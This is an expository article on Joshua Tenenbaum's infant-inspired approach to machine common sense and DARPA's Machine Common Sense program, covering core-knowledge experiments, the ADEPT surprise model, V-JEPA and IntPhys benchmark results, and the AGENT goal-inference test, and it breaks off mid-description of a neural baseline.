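# Joshua Tenenbaum's developmental approach to machine common sense and DARPA's Machine Common Sense program

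## What infants know and what DARPA asked machines to match

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds computer models of how people understand the world. With Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, and several other colleagues, he works on artificial intelligence that starts with what infants understand about objects and people and learns from there. In October 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, invited proposals for a four-year program called Machine Common Sense. One part of the program aimed to match the abilities of an 18-month-old child and helped fund his team's work.

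Common sense, in this field, means everyday understanding that people rarely put into words. Much of it is either intuitive physics or intuitive psychology. Intuitive physics is the understanding of how objects persist, move, collide and fall, which a toddler uses to stack cups, notice a mistake and fix it. Intuitive psychology is the understanding of what other agents want, what they prefer and how much effort their actions take. A toddler who sees a man with his arms full bump against a closed cabinet, and comes over to help, is using it.

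Tenenbaum, Saxe and Schulz (2022) named the people behind the effort in the talk *Developing Intelligence Mission*. At MIT, Rebecca Saxe studies how infants and adults work out what goes on in other minds, and Laura Schulz studies how children learn by exploring. Vikash Mansinghka leads the work on the programming tools the models need. From outside MIT, Tenenbaum named Spelke, Tomer Ullman (a Harvard professor who had worked with him for years) and Danny Gutfreund of IBM. DARPA was one of several funders, so the group's output and the program's output only partly overlap.

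### Turing's notebook

The idea of building a machine that learns as a child does is almost as old as the computer. Turing (1950) suggested that programmers write a program for a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to imitate an adult mind. He expected the first attempts to go badly, so an experimenter would build one child machine, test how well it learned, change the design and try again. This process would resemble evolution but run faster, because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause. The plan looked practical only if the machine's starting state was simple. Turing guessed that it was, writing that a child's brain is presumably something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets."

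Tenenbaum keeps Turing's plan to build a child machine but rejects his view of the child's mind as a mostly blank notebook. He credits Turing for writing "presumably", since nobody in 1950 knew what infants understood. Decades of research have since found that infants start with far more structure than Turing supposed and learn in ways that go well beyond copying from a blackboard. Tenenbaum and colleagues also blame the blank-notebook view for the failure of earlier attempts to build a child machine. That is more a historical judgement than a finding, and it is a little harsh on Turing, who went on to mention the opposite design, a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. Tenenbaum wants to build in knowledge of objects and people rather than the definitions and propositions Turing had in mind.

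### Core knowledge and the drawbridge

Tenenbaum relies on Spelke's theory of core knowledge for his account of the starting state. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that infants have at least six core systems for reasoning about objects, agents, places, number, geometry and the social world. Each lies between perception and belief. Like perception, it works automatically and without awareness once the infant attends to the right sort of thing, but like belief, it deals with properties that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object or the intention behind a reach. Spelke holds that the systems are ancient, shared with other animals, and active throughout adult life.

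Infants' expectations about objects are also narrow. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out one at a time from opposite sides of a single screen. When they removed the screen, the infants gave no sign of expecting two objects rather than one. In a different experiment, objects came out one at a time from behind two screens with a visible gap between them, and infants looked longer when only one object was there at the end. Spelke interprets these results to mean that infants track objects by their paths through space, without regard to whether an object is a duck or a shoe.

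Infants cannot report what they know, so psychologists infer it from their gaze. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees a possible event and an impossible one, and an observer times how long the infant looks at each. Psychologists treat longer looking at the impossible event as a sign of surprise.

The classic example is object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought it began at about nine months, because younger infants don't try to lift a cloth to get the toy underneath. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) suggested that younger infants might know where the toy is but be unable to coordinate lifting the cloth with grasping the toy. They therefore wanted a test that required only looking.

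Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen that swung up from the floor like a drawbridge. They first watched it swing back and forth through a full 180 degrees with nothing behind it until their looking time had fallen by half, a decline psychologists call habituation. An experimenter then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen kept going through the full 180 degrees, then came back down to reveal the box intact. To create the impossible event, the experimenter used a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage without a box, switching the lights from one stage to the other when the screen reached the box. Adults who watched saw only a flicker.

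By this point the infants had grown bored with the full swing, so an infant who forgot about the box as soon as it disappeared should have preferred the shorter movement, which was new. Instead, the infants looked longer at the full swing, which the box should have made impossible. They did so on all three pairs of trials, and a difference that large would occur by chance about four times in ten thousand. To check whether infants simply liked watching the full swing more, Baillargeon and colleagues repeated the procedure with 22 other infants and put the box to one side, out of the screen's path. The overall preference disappeared. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used the method with even younger infants.

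Not everyone accepts this interpretation. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, habituated 36 infants to one of three versions of the event, tested all of them on four, and concluded that a mix of preferences for the new and the familiar explained the looking times. This is plausible because the impossible event contains the same movement the infants had been watching, and infants who have not fully habituated to it may still prefer it. The original control experiment is evidence against this explanation, since the full swing was equally familiar there, but it does not rule it out, because the control infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials. Evidence from other methods strengthens the case for early object knowledge. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*,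 notes that experiments measuring reaching rather than looking support the same conclusions about objects, and that studies of young animals support many of them.

Psychologists also dispute the architecture. Some think each core system is distinct and largely self-contained from the start, while others think the domains interact from the beginning of life. Spelke holds, for example, that the system for agents and the system for social beings do not communicate before about ten months, so younger infants cannot understand a social goal such as helping. Hamlin (2023), in *Core morality?*, reviews evidence that they can. Spelke answers that an infant who favours a helpful puppet may merely see it as the more effective agent, because it got the stuck character moving again.

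Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) raise a different objection, that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in any particular child. Spelke replies that they set an impossible standard if every form of stimulation counts as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out. The gap is still a problem for engineers who want to build a machine, because a theory of what infants know at five months gives them something to copy but less help with how that knowledge developed.

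### A game engine in the head

To turn infant findings into a working model, Tenenbaum's team needed to express infants' expectations in a form a computer could run. Their first tool is the probabilistic program, which uses random choices to describe how a scene or an action might have come about. The program can be run forwards to produce possible outcomes, or backwards from an outcome to infer which choices could have caused it.

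In one of Tenenbaum's examples, a child wonders whether a rolling ball will knock over a stack of blocks with a bird sitting on top. The child does not know exactly how heavy the blocks are or how fast the ball will go. A probabilistic program picks a plausible value for each unknown, works out what would happen, and repeats the process with new values. If the stack falls in seven runs out of ten, the program estimates the chance of a fall at about 70%. It also uses these runs to predict which way the blocks will go and what will happen to the bird.

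Now suppose that the ball hits the stack and the stack stands. Perhaps the bottom block is heavier than it looks. Say that a heavy and a light block were equally likely beforehand, and that the stack survives in 80% of runs with a heavy block and 20% with a light one (the numbers are only for illustration). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

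$$P(\text{heavy} \mid \text{stands}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

So a single surprising event raises the estimate from 50% to 80%, with no new training. Tenenbaum's team applies the same backward reasoning to people in a method called inverse planning. They assume that an agent acts efficiently and infer which goals would explain what it did.

The second tool, the game engine, supplies the physics. Video game developers use this software to compute how objects move and collide without programming each scene from scratch. It takes shortcuts, because a game has to run in real time and only has to look right. Ullman and Tenenbaum hypothesize that people have something similar in their heads. As Spelke describes it, this mental engine holds a rough three-dimensional layout of objects, each with a size, a coarse shape, a mass, a position and a motion. At every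 time step, it uses approximate Newtonian mechanics to compute the next layout. An object that passes behind a screen stays in the layout, so the model has object permanence because of how it represents the world.

The first evidence came from adults. Tenenbaum's team showed people pictures of block towers, asked how likely each was to fall, and compared their answers with a simulation model's estimates. According to MIT School of Science's *Reverse-engineering common sense in the human mind and brain*, an account of a talk Tenenbaum gave in 2016, the model's ratings closely followed people's guesses even where the guesses were wrong about the real physics. These shared errors matter more than the overall fit, because a model that was merely good at physics would have got the deceptive towers right. In a variation described in the 2022 talk, viewers learn that grey blocks weigh ten times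 as much as green ones. Recolouring a tower changed the predictions of both the people and the model, although its shape stayed the same.

None of this yet amounts to a machine that learns like a child. In 2022 Tenenbaum said that much of the progress so far concerned the starting state and was not really about learning. If knowledge takes the form of a program, then learning means finding a better program, which is a hard search. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its numerical weights, using calculus to find which adjustments reduce its error. Calculus gives no such guidance for changing a program. Tenenbaum and colleagues take it as a working hypothesis that children somehow manage the search. Spelke notes that Ullman and Tenenbaum have not discussed how the first engine could arise in a newborn. She guesses that spontaneous brain activity before birth simulates moving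 objects.

### DARPA's call

In *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), its call for proposals of 19 October, DARPA wrote that AI systems did single jobs well but needed developers to train or program them for every situation. It attributed this to missing background knowledge. Anyone who hears "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" knows that the canyon was not in the air, and nobody would think to say so. DARPA argued that without such knowledge a machine cannot behave sensibly in unforeseen situations, talk naturally with people or learn from new experience. It called the lack "perhaps the most significant barrier" between narrow applications and more general, human-like AI.

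Researchers had been trying to supply the missing knowledge since the 1950s. A few days before the call appeared, David Gunning, the DARPA manager in charge of the program, reviewed these attempts in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018). The best-known effort, Cyc, had spent 35 years writing common sense down as logical statements, but Gunning judged that its black-or-white symbols never quite matched human concepts. Systems that gathered facts from the web grew much faster but lacked the understanding to do more than look up answers. His reasons for trying again included new deep learning methods and psychologists' new ability to map what children know at each age. He cited Tenenbaum's model of intuitive physics as an example of what such a map made possible.

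DARPA split the work into three strands:

- Several teams would build models that learn from experience, like a child, and reproduce the abilities of infants up to 18 months. Each team needed expertise in both AI and developmental psychology.
- A single team would build the test environment, turn infant experiments into test problems and examine the child-like models every six months.
- Several further teams would build systems that learn by reading the web, "like a research librarian", and answer questions about what an average American adult knows.

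The web-reading systems had to answer question sets from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle. The target rose from 50% correct in the first year to 80% in the fourth. In one example from MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense*, one of two identical plants is near a window and the other is in a dark room, and the system must say which gas the plant near the window will produce more of. This part of the program had little to do with infants, and its teams did not need psychologists.

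For its child-like models, DARPA adopted the six domains of core knowledge and concentrated on objects, agents and places. It noted the dispute over whether these are separate systems but did not try to settle it, because both sides agree that the abilities appear early and that later learning builds on them. Gunning listed ten milestones for objects, eleven for agents and four for places, each with supporting research. They range from expecting that objects do not pass through one another, for which he cited the drawbridge study, to helping a person who plainly needs help. He warned readers to imagine error bars on both the ages and the groupings. Tenenbaum, Spelke, Saxe and Ullman had done some of the supporting experiments, so their team would be working towards milestones that its own members had helped to establish.

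The test team was to examine each milestone at three levels. For prediction, the model watches videos like those used in infant experiments and must produce a measurable violation-of-expectation signal (a surprise score), which the testers compare with the infants' reactions. For learning from experience, the videos or simulations introduce a new object, agent or place, and the model must learn its properties. For problem solving, the model must perform a task. The yearly targets set the share of milestones at which a model should match human performance.

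| Year | Prediction | Learning from experience | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | none | none |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | none |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% |

On Gunning's list of 25, the first-year target would be seven or eight milestones, though DARPA expected the test team to refine and extend the list. DARPA described the targets as the expected pace of progress and said it did not intend to drop teams based on them. The targets seem inconsistent with the call's main goal of models with the cognitive capabilities of an 18-month-old by the end of the program, because a model could meet every target in the table and still fail half of the problem-solving milestones.

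DARPA did not take sides on the question that Turing had left open. Performer teams, the research groups that DARPA paid to build systems, could build in knowledge beforehand, have their systems learn everything from scratch, or do something in between, using any mix of symbolic, probabilistic and deep-learning methods. Each team also had to design its own training and find the data for it. This left teams free to try very different ideas, but it made their scores harder to interpret, because a gap between two models could come from the built-in structure or from the training. Tenenbaum's team built a good deal of knowledge into ADEPT, its model of objects that pass out of sight, and into the planning models that it tried on AGENT, a set of test scenes about goals and the effort needed to reach them.

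## Objects: a model that is surprised by impossible events

ADEPT builds on two earlier studies that compared people with physics simulations. One is *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013), which tested adults with block towers. The researchers gave their model the blocks as objects, so it did not have to find them in an image.

The other study, *Pure reasoning in 12-month-old infants as probabilistic inference* (2011), connected simulation to how long infants look at an event. Téglás, Bonatti, Tenenbaum and three colleagues showed infants a few objects bouncing inside a container with an opening. A screen then hid the objects, and one of them came out. A physics simulation gave the probability of each outcome, and the infants looked longer at the less probable ones. Surprise therefore seems to come in degrees, so a model can try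 to predict it as a number.

In *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019), Smith, Mei and colleagues set out to compute a numerical measure of surprise from raw video. Their co-authors included Spelke, Tenenbaum and Ullman.

### From video to a surprise score

ADEPT stands for "Approximate Derenderer, Extended Physics, and Tracking". A graphics program renders a scene by turning a description of objects into a picture, and a derenderer does the reverse. In ADEPT, a neural network first divides each video frame into segments, one per object. A second network estimates each object's type, size, position, velocity and rotation from the current frame and two slightly earlier ones. The type is either a large thin box, which usually serves as a screen, or an ellipsoid, which roughly represents any other object, such as a toy truck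 or a toy bunny. Smith and colleagues left out finer detail so that the model could handle objects it had not seen before. They also noted that young infants pay little attention to shape when they track objects, as in Xu and Carey's experiment with the duck and the shoe.

A physics engine then moves the blobs forward in time, with some randomness added. An ordinary engine gives practically no probability to an object vanishing, so if one did vanish, none of the model's guesses would fit the video and the tracking would break down. Smith and colleagues therefore extended the physics so that at any moment, with very low probability, an object can appear, disappear or change its velocity for no reason.

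ADEPT uses a particle filter to track what it cannot observe. This standard method maintains many guesses at once. Each guess, or particle, is a complete description of the scene, with a weight that reflects how well it has fitted the video so far. At every frame, the engine advances all the particles and the filter compares each one with the networks' output. Particles that fit gain weight, and the filter copies the heavier ones and drops the lighter ones. When a ball rolls behind a screen, particles that still contain the ball lose no weight, because the screen would hide it.

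The probability of what the model observes at time $t$, given everything before it, is approximately

$$p(o_t \mid o_{<t}) \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_t^{(m)}\, p\!\left(o_t \mid s_t^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $M$ is the number of particles, $s_t^{(m)}$ is the scene according to particle $m$, and $w_t^{(m)}$ is that particle's weight going into the frame. The last term measures how well the particle's scene fits the observation, based on how much the predicted and observed outlines overlap. The surprise score at time $t$ is the negative logarithm of the sum, so improbable observations get high scores. A video's score is the highest surprise score it reaches at any moment.

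In this example, a ball has rolled behind a screen and the screen is about to come down. The table shows four particles with invented numbers. ADEPT uses more particles and computes the values.

| Particle | Weight | Fit if the ball is there | Fit if nothing is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball a little to the left | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.0001 |
| Ball in the middle | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Ball a little to the right | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
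| Ball has vanished | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

If the ball is there, the weighted sum is about 0.6 and the surprise score is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.5$. If nothing is there, the three particles with a ball contribute almost nothing, and the sum is about 0.001:

$$0.999 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9 \approx 0.001, \qquad -\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$$

The score jumps from 0.5 to 6.9. The filter then updates the weights, raising the particle without a ball from 0.1% of the total to about 90%. At the next frame the score drops back to about 0.2, because most of the weight is now on a particle that predicts no ball. Without the extended physics there would be no such particle, and the score would stay high as long as the empty space remained in view.

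### Eight impossible events

Smith and colleagues trained ADEPT's networks on 1,000 computer-generated videos of objects moving without colliding. They tested the model on 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, most of them based on infant experiments. Every scenario pairs an impossible event with similar possible ones, and none of the test objects had appeared in training. They scored the model by relative accuracy, the share of pairs in which the impossible video gets the higher surprise score, which would be 50% by guessing.

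For comparison, they trained three neural networks without a built-in representation of objects. Two, an encoder-decoder and a generative adversarial network (GAN), predict the outlines in a later frame from two earlier frames. The third is an LSTM, a network with a memory.

| Scenario | Impossible event | ADEPT | Encoder-decoder | GAN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | An object appears from nowhere behind a screen | 77% | 51% | 63% | 47% |
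| Vanish | An object disappears behind a screen | 83% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Overturn (long) | A screen swings through an object, then back to reveal it | 73% | 53% | 84% | 63% |
| Overturn (short) | The same, ending after the first swing | 79% | 61% | 81% | 52% |
| Discontinuous (invisible) | One object gets from screen to screen without crossing the gap | 79% | 77% | 76% | 34% |
| Discontinuous (visible) | One object visibly crosses the gap, but two are there at the end | 80% | 82% | 60% | 53% |
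| Delay | An object passes behind a screen impossibly fast | 76% | 29% | 60% | 40% |
| Block | An object ends up on the far side of a solid wall | 68% | 52% | 44% | 44% |
| Average | | 79% | 57% | 63% | 47% |

ADEPT was the only model to beat chance in all eight scenarios, but the comparison favours it. Its physics was built in, while the other networks had to learn theirs from videos in which nothing collided, so they had no obvious way to learn that solid objects block one another. The GAN still got the highest score on the long version of the drawbridge event, though it was probably responding to something other than solidity, such as an unfamiliar movement.

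ADEPT's mistakes came from both its perception and its tracking. In one drawbridge video, the networks wrongly estimated how far the screen had turned, so the model placed the object underneath it and registered no surprise. In a wall video, the object turned up on the wrong side of the wall. ADEPT compares positions by straight-line distance and ignores whatever lies between them, so it treated the short jump through the wall as a small perception error.

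Smith and colleagues also had 60 adults rate 64 scenes on a scale from "not at all surprising" to "extremely surprising". Each person saw either the possible or the impossible version of a scene, but not both. ADEPT came close to the adults' relative accuracy in six scenarios and fell well short in Create and Block. Overall, it deviated from the human results less than half as much as any other model did.

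Infants inspired the model, but the test used adults. The 2019 meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked for more justification of this choice. The team later explained, in *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2020), that they could measure adults' responses more precisely than infants' and hoped to use the results to predict how infants would react. That order of work is sensible, but it leaves the match with infants untested. Adults' years of experience could also produce the same ratings without core knowledge.

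In the 2020 study, 60 adults pressed a key whenever something surprised them, and another 95 chose explanations from a list. In 56% of the key-press responses to the long drawbridge video, people marked more than one surprise, usually when the screen passed through the object's space and again when the object reappeared. Only 23% of the explanations included more than one, which suggests that many people settled on a single cause afterwards. ADEPT's surprise scores often rose at about the same moments as people's key presses, although they rose too early in the drawbridge video.

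The 2019 ADEPT paper's acknowledgements list the Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and Honda as funders, but not DARPA. The model shows how Tenenbaum's team approached the problem DARPA had set, but nothing in the paper indicates that it was a product of Machine Common Sense.

IntPhys, a collection of possible and impossible videos that Riochet and colleagues introduced in 2018, links ADEPT more closely to DARPA's program. Its 2019 version was announced as the program's first evaluation. Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on the original version's object-permanence videos, after retraining its perception to handle more complex textures. ADEPT scored 73%, against 65% for the best of the other networks.

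### Does object knowledge have to be built in?

ADEPT shows that built-in structure can be enough for these tests, though not that it is necessary. Its designers built in both the division of the world into lasting objects and the physics those objects obey. Other researchers have since tried to do without one or both.

In 2022, Piloto, Weinstein, Battaglia and Botvinick of DeepMind published PLATO, a model that is still given objects but learns physics. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe it as receiving input already organised by object and learning its expectations from that input. Battaglia had led the block-tower study, so he has worked on both sides of this dispute.

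Fränken, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, asked whether a general-purpose learner could discover objects for itself. Their system converts ten frames of a simple animation into patterns of filled and empty cells, then searches for the shortest program that explains how the patterns change. Suppose a block moves steadily to the right, goes behind a barrier and comes out again. A program that shifts the block by the same amount at every step explains all ten frames if the block continues to exist while hidden, so object permanence follows from finding a simple explanation. The system found such programs after about 1,000 search steps, although it learned less readily when the block never reappeared. It also judged whether two visible pieces belonged to one object or two in much the way infants do.

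This is good evidence that a learner does not need a special system for objects to learn object permanence. But one of the basic operations this learner started with moves an entire pattern sideways without changing its shape, which is a good part of what it means to be a rigid object. The animations were also far simpler than anything an infant sees.

The most direct challenge to built-in knowledge came from Meta. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a neural network that learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. Its encoder turns the video into a representation, a set of numbers that summarises what is in each region, and its predictor estimates the representation of the missing regions. Because V-JEPA predicts these summaries rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable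 detail. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the example of a street scene, in which the cars matter but the leaves on the trees do not. Garrido and colleagues calculated a surprise score by measuring the distance between the model's predicted representation of the next frames and the representation of the real frames.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, with no training on the test and no built-in representation of objects. A smaller version averaged 86% on object permanence, where ADEPT had scored 73%, though the scoring differed. Even a model trained on 128 hours of video beat chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that core knowledge does not need to be hardwired.

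The results don't support that conclusion for some principles. V-JEPA scored only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other collections. On both, the smaller version did no better on solidity than untrained networks, within statistical error. Five-month-olds succeeded in the drawbridge experiment, which tests solidity. Garrido and colleagues suspected that the model processed too few frames per second to follow precise interactions.

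Some of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), from 1,416 realistic videos with complex backgrounds, shadows and, in many cases, a moving camera. The videos come in groups of four, arranged so that the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight ahead on an open path but not through a brick. This serves the same purpose as the control experiment in the drawbridge study, since a model cannot succeed just by preferring one kind of movement. On this test, models lost nearly all of their earlier high scores.

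| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 (main set) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B (video prediction) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model with video input) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

The models' figures are flattering, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

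Perhaps the models did poorly because they were trained on the wrong videos. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training V-JEPA on 472 hours of footage from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, exactly chance. Su, LeGris and colleagues suggested that vision alone may not be enough, and that children may learn physics partly by moving around and acting on things. But every model in the comparison scored close to chance, including V-JEPA 2, which reached only 52% with over 1.7 million hours of training video, so the results are weak evidence about which training data is better. The footage was also a small fraction of what a child sees.

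Scores on IntPhys 2 rose only modestly in 2026. The highest scores come from probes, which are classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal representations to separate possible events from impossible ones. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of roughly 55% to 68%, depending on the model and the principle. A probe learns from labelled examples of impossible events, so its accuracy is not comparable with a surprise score. These figures do not include the strongest general-purpose models of 2026. On the original IntPhys, Xie and Alanwar raised V-JEPA 2's score from 84.2% to 93.3% with a little extra training, but this is still below the 98% that V-JEPA scored earlier.

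Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, question whether a high surprise score reflects any understanding of physics. An object that teleports also breaks the usual patterns of motion in video, so a model could react to it without representing objects. The researchers altered existing test videos to separate the two. A left-right flip leaves the physics intact, while turning a video upside down or running it backwards makes falling objects behave impossibly. On GRASP, V-JEPA reacted to the changes that broke the physics, but on IntPhys, where it had scored 98%, it reacted to the left-right flips instead.

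Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, found a similar problem with a simpler test. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and in each case made it either stop or keep falling. V-JEPA 2's average surprise score was higher for stopping in both cases, so a ball landing on a platform scored as more surprising than a ball passing through one.

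The usual surprise score can also be misleading because it is averaged over the whole picture and ignores where the surprise occurs. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared it with the score at the spot where the impossible event occurs. For a V-JEPA model partway through training on children's head-camera footage, the two scores gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the model was right by the averaged score but wrong by the local one.

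These findings support built-in structure. Smith and colleagues argued that an object's appearance changes with angle, lighting and whatever is in front of it, while its properties mostly stay the same, so a model that starts from objects should generalise better. ADEPT is designed to keep a hidden ball in its description of the scene. To test whether V-JEPA 2 does anything similar, Xie and Alanwar hid a moving ball and compared the model's prediction for the hidden region with two versions of the video, one with the ball and one without. For one version of the model, the prediction was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. When most of the surrounding picture was also hidden, as it is in training, the same model's predictions stayed closer to the video with the ball for about a second.

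But the gap took little training to close. After 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes of balls going into boxes, the model's predictions treated a ball in a closed box as still there in every test scene. IntPhys scores also rose, but they rose after training without boxes too, which is another reason not to treat the benchmark as a measure of permanence. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) takes the same approach on a larger scale, with 1.5 million training examples of permanence and solidity for video generators. So a network can learn permanence without a built-in list of objects. In both cases, though, the researchers supplied some of the structure by choosing the principle and designing the training examples, and infants get no such training.

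## Agents: inferring goals from the cost of actions

The objects in ADEPT's videos move as physics dictates. Agents also move to get what they want, and an observer has to infer their goals from their actions. About a year before DARPA's call, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants judge how much an agent values a goal by the effort it makes to reach it. According to the McGovern Institute's *How badly do you want something* (2017), an MIT account of the study, Tenenbaum helped Spelke direct the research in her laboratory.

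In the first experiment, 24 infants watched animations of a round character and two others, a square and a triangle. Whenever the round character set off towards one of them, a barrier fell in its way. It jumped over a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped over a medium barrier to reach the triangle and turned back only at a high one. The infants therefore saw it reach the two characters equally often and give up on them equally often. In the test, the round character stood between the other two on level ground and went to one of them. The infants looked for an average of 28 seconds when it chose the square and 22 seconds when it chose the triangle.

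A higher barrier also means a longer and faster jump, so the infants might have responded to the movement instead of the effort. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness, then with gaps of different widths, and got the same result each time. Each experiment alone is only moderately strong evidence, but across all 80 infants, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

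The experiments don't establish what infants count as a cost. Before the trials with gaps, the infants saw a ball roll over the edge and shatter, so a wide gap may have looked dangerous as well as tiring. *Dangerous Ground*, a later infant study, addressed this question and found that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

### Reward minus cost

Liu and colleagues explained the result with inverse planning. An observer assumes that an agent chooses actions with high utility, where the utility $U$ of taking action $A$ to reach goal $S$ is the reward of the goal minus the cost of the action:

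$$U(A,S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

The observer sees the action but not the rewards, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

$$P(R, C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid R, C)\, P(R, C)$$

The last term is what the observer believed about rewards and costs beforehand. The term before it is the probability that an agent with those rewards and costs would act as this one did. Agents don't always choose the best action, so the model needs a rule that makes better actions more likely without making them certain. For a choice between going and staying put, a common rule is

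$$P(\text{go}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R - C)}}$$

Suppose that the low, medium and high barriers cost the agent 1, 3 and 5, and that the observer considers two possibilities equally likely: the triangle is worth 4 to the agent and the square 2, or the other way round. These numbers are only for illustration. The table gives the probability of each thing the infants saw.

| What the agent does | If it prefers the triangle | If it prefers the square |
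|---|---|---|
| Jumps the low barrier for the square | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Refuses the medium barrier for the square | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Jumps the medium barrier for the triangle | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Refuses the high barrier for the triangle | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| All four | 0.29 | 0.066 |

The probability that the agent prefers the triangle is then $0.29 / (0.29 + 0.066) \approx 0.81$. Almost all the evidence comes from the medium barrier, where the cost was the same for both goals but the agent made different choices.

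The observer can now use the model to predict what the agent will choose on level ground, where the costs are equal. Under the same rule, an agent that prefers the triangle chooses it 88% of the time. Allowing for the 19% chance that the agent prefers the square, the observer expects it to choose the triangle about 74% of the time. If surprise is the negative logarithm of a choice's probability, as in ADEPT, it is 0.3 for the triangle and 1.3 for the square.

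Liu and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones that considered only cost, only reward, or particular visual cues. Only the full model accounted for all three experiments and several earlier infant studies. The model doesn't explain where the ability comes from. Ten-month-olds can't jump over barriers, but they may have learned about effort from lifting their own arms or from watching other people.

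### AGENT: the same logic as a test for machines

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned this study and several similar ones into a test for machines. The team came from MIT, IBM and Harvard and included Tenenbaum, Spelke, Ullman and Gutfreund. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release "Common Sense AI" dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) describes the work as part of their project with DARPA.

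AGENT consists of 8,400 short 3D animations in which a ball, cone or cube makes its way to an object past walls, ramps, platforms or gaps. Each trial has a familiarization phase, which shows how a particular agent behaves, and a test phase, which shows the same agent either behaving consistently or doing something surprising. There are four scenarios:

- Goal preferences: the agent has always gone to one of two objects, and now goes to the other.
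- Action efficiency: the agent has been jumping over a wall, and still jumps when the wall is gone.
- Unobserved constraints: the agent takes a detour partly hidden by a screen, and the screen falls to reveal nothing that would justify the detour.
- Cost-reward trade-offs: the agent accepts a harder obstacle for one object than for the other, as in the 2017 study, and then chooses the object it made less effort to reach.

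Each scenario has variants designed to detect models that rely on simple heuristics. In one action-efficiency variant, the surprising agent goes straight through a wall, so a model that always predicts the straightest path will give the wrong answer.

Shu and colleagues tried two models. BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge) combines inverse planning with a physics simulator, much like the game engine that Tenenbaum and Ullman hypothesize in people. It takes the positions and sizes of everything in the scene and builds a rough copy, with cubes for obstacles and spheres for everything else. It then guesses the physical properties, the agent's reward for each object and how much the agent dislikes exerting force. For each guess, a planner finds the path with the highest reward minus cost. The closer this path is to the one the agent took, the more weight the guess gets. The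 model gives the observed path a likelihood of $e^{-0.2D}$, where $D$ is the distance between the two paths, so a distance of 10 units gives about 0.14. The surprise score is the average distance between the paths BIPaCK predicts for the test video and the path the agent takes.

ToMnet-G is a neural network with no built-in planner or physics. It compresses the familiarization videos into a set of numbers that describes the agent's character, combines this with the layout of the test scene and predicts a path. It learns from the training videos, which show only expected behaviour. Its surprise score also measures how far the agent's actual path is from the predicted one.

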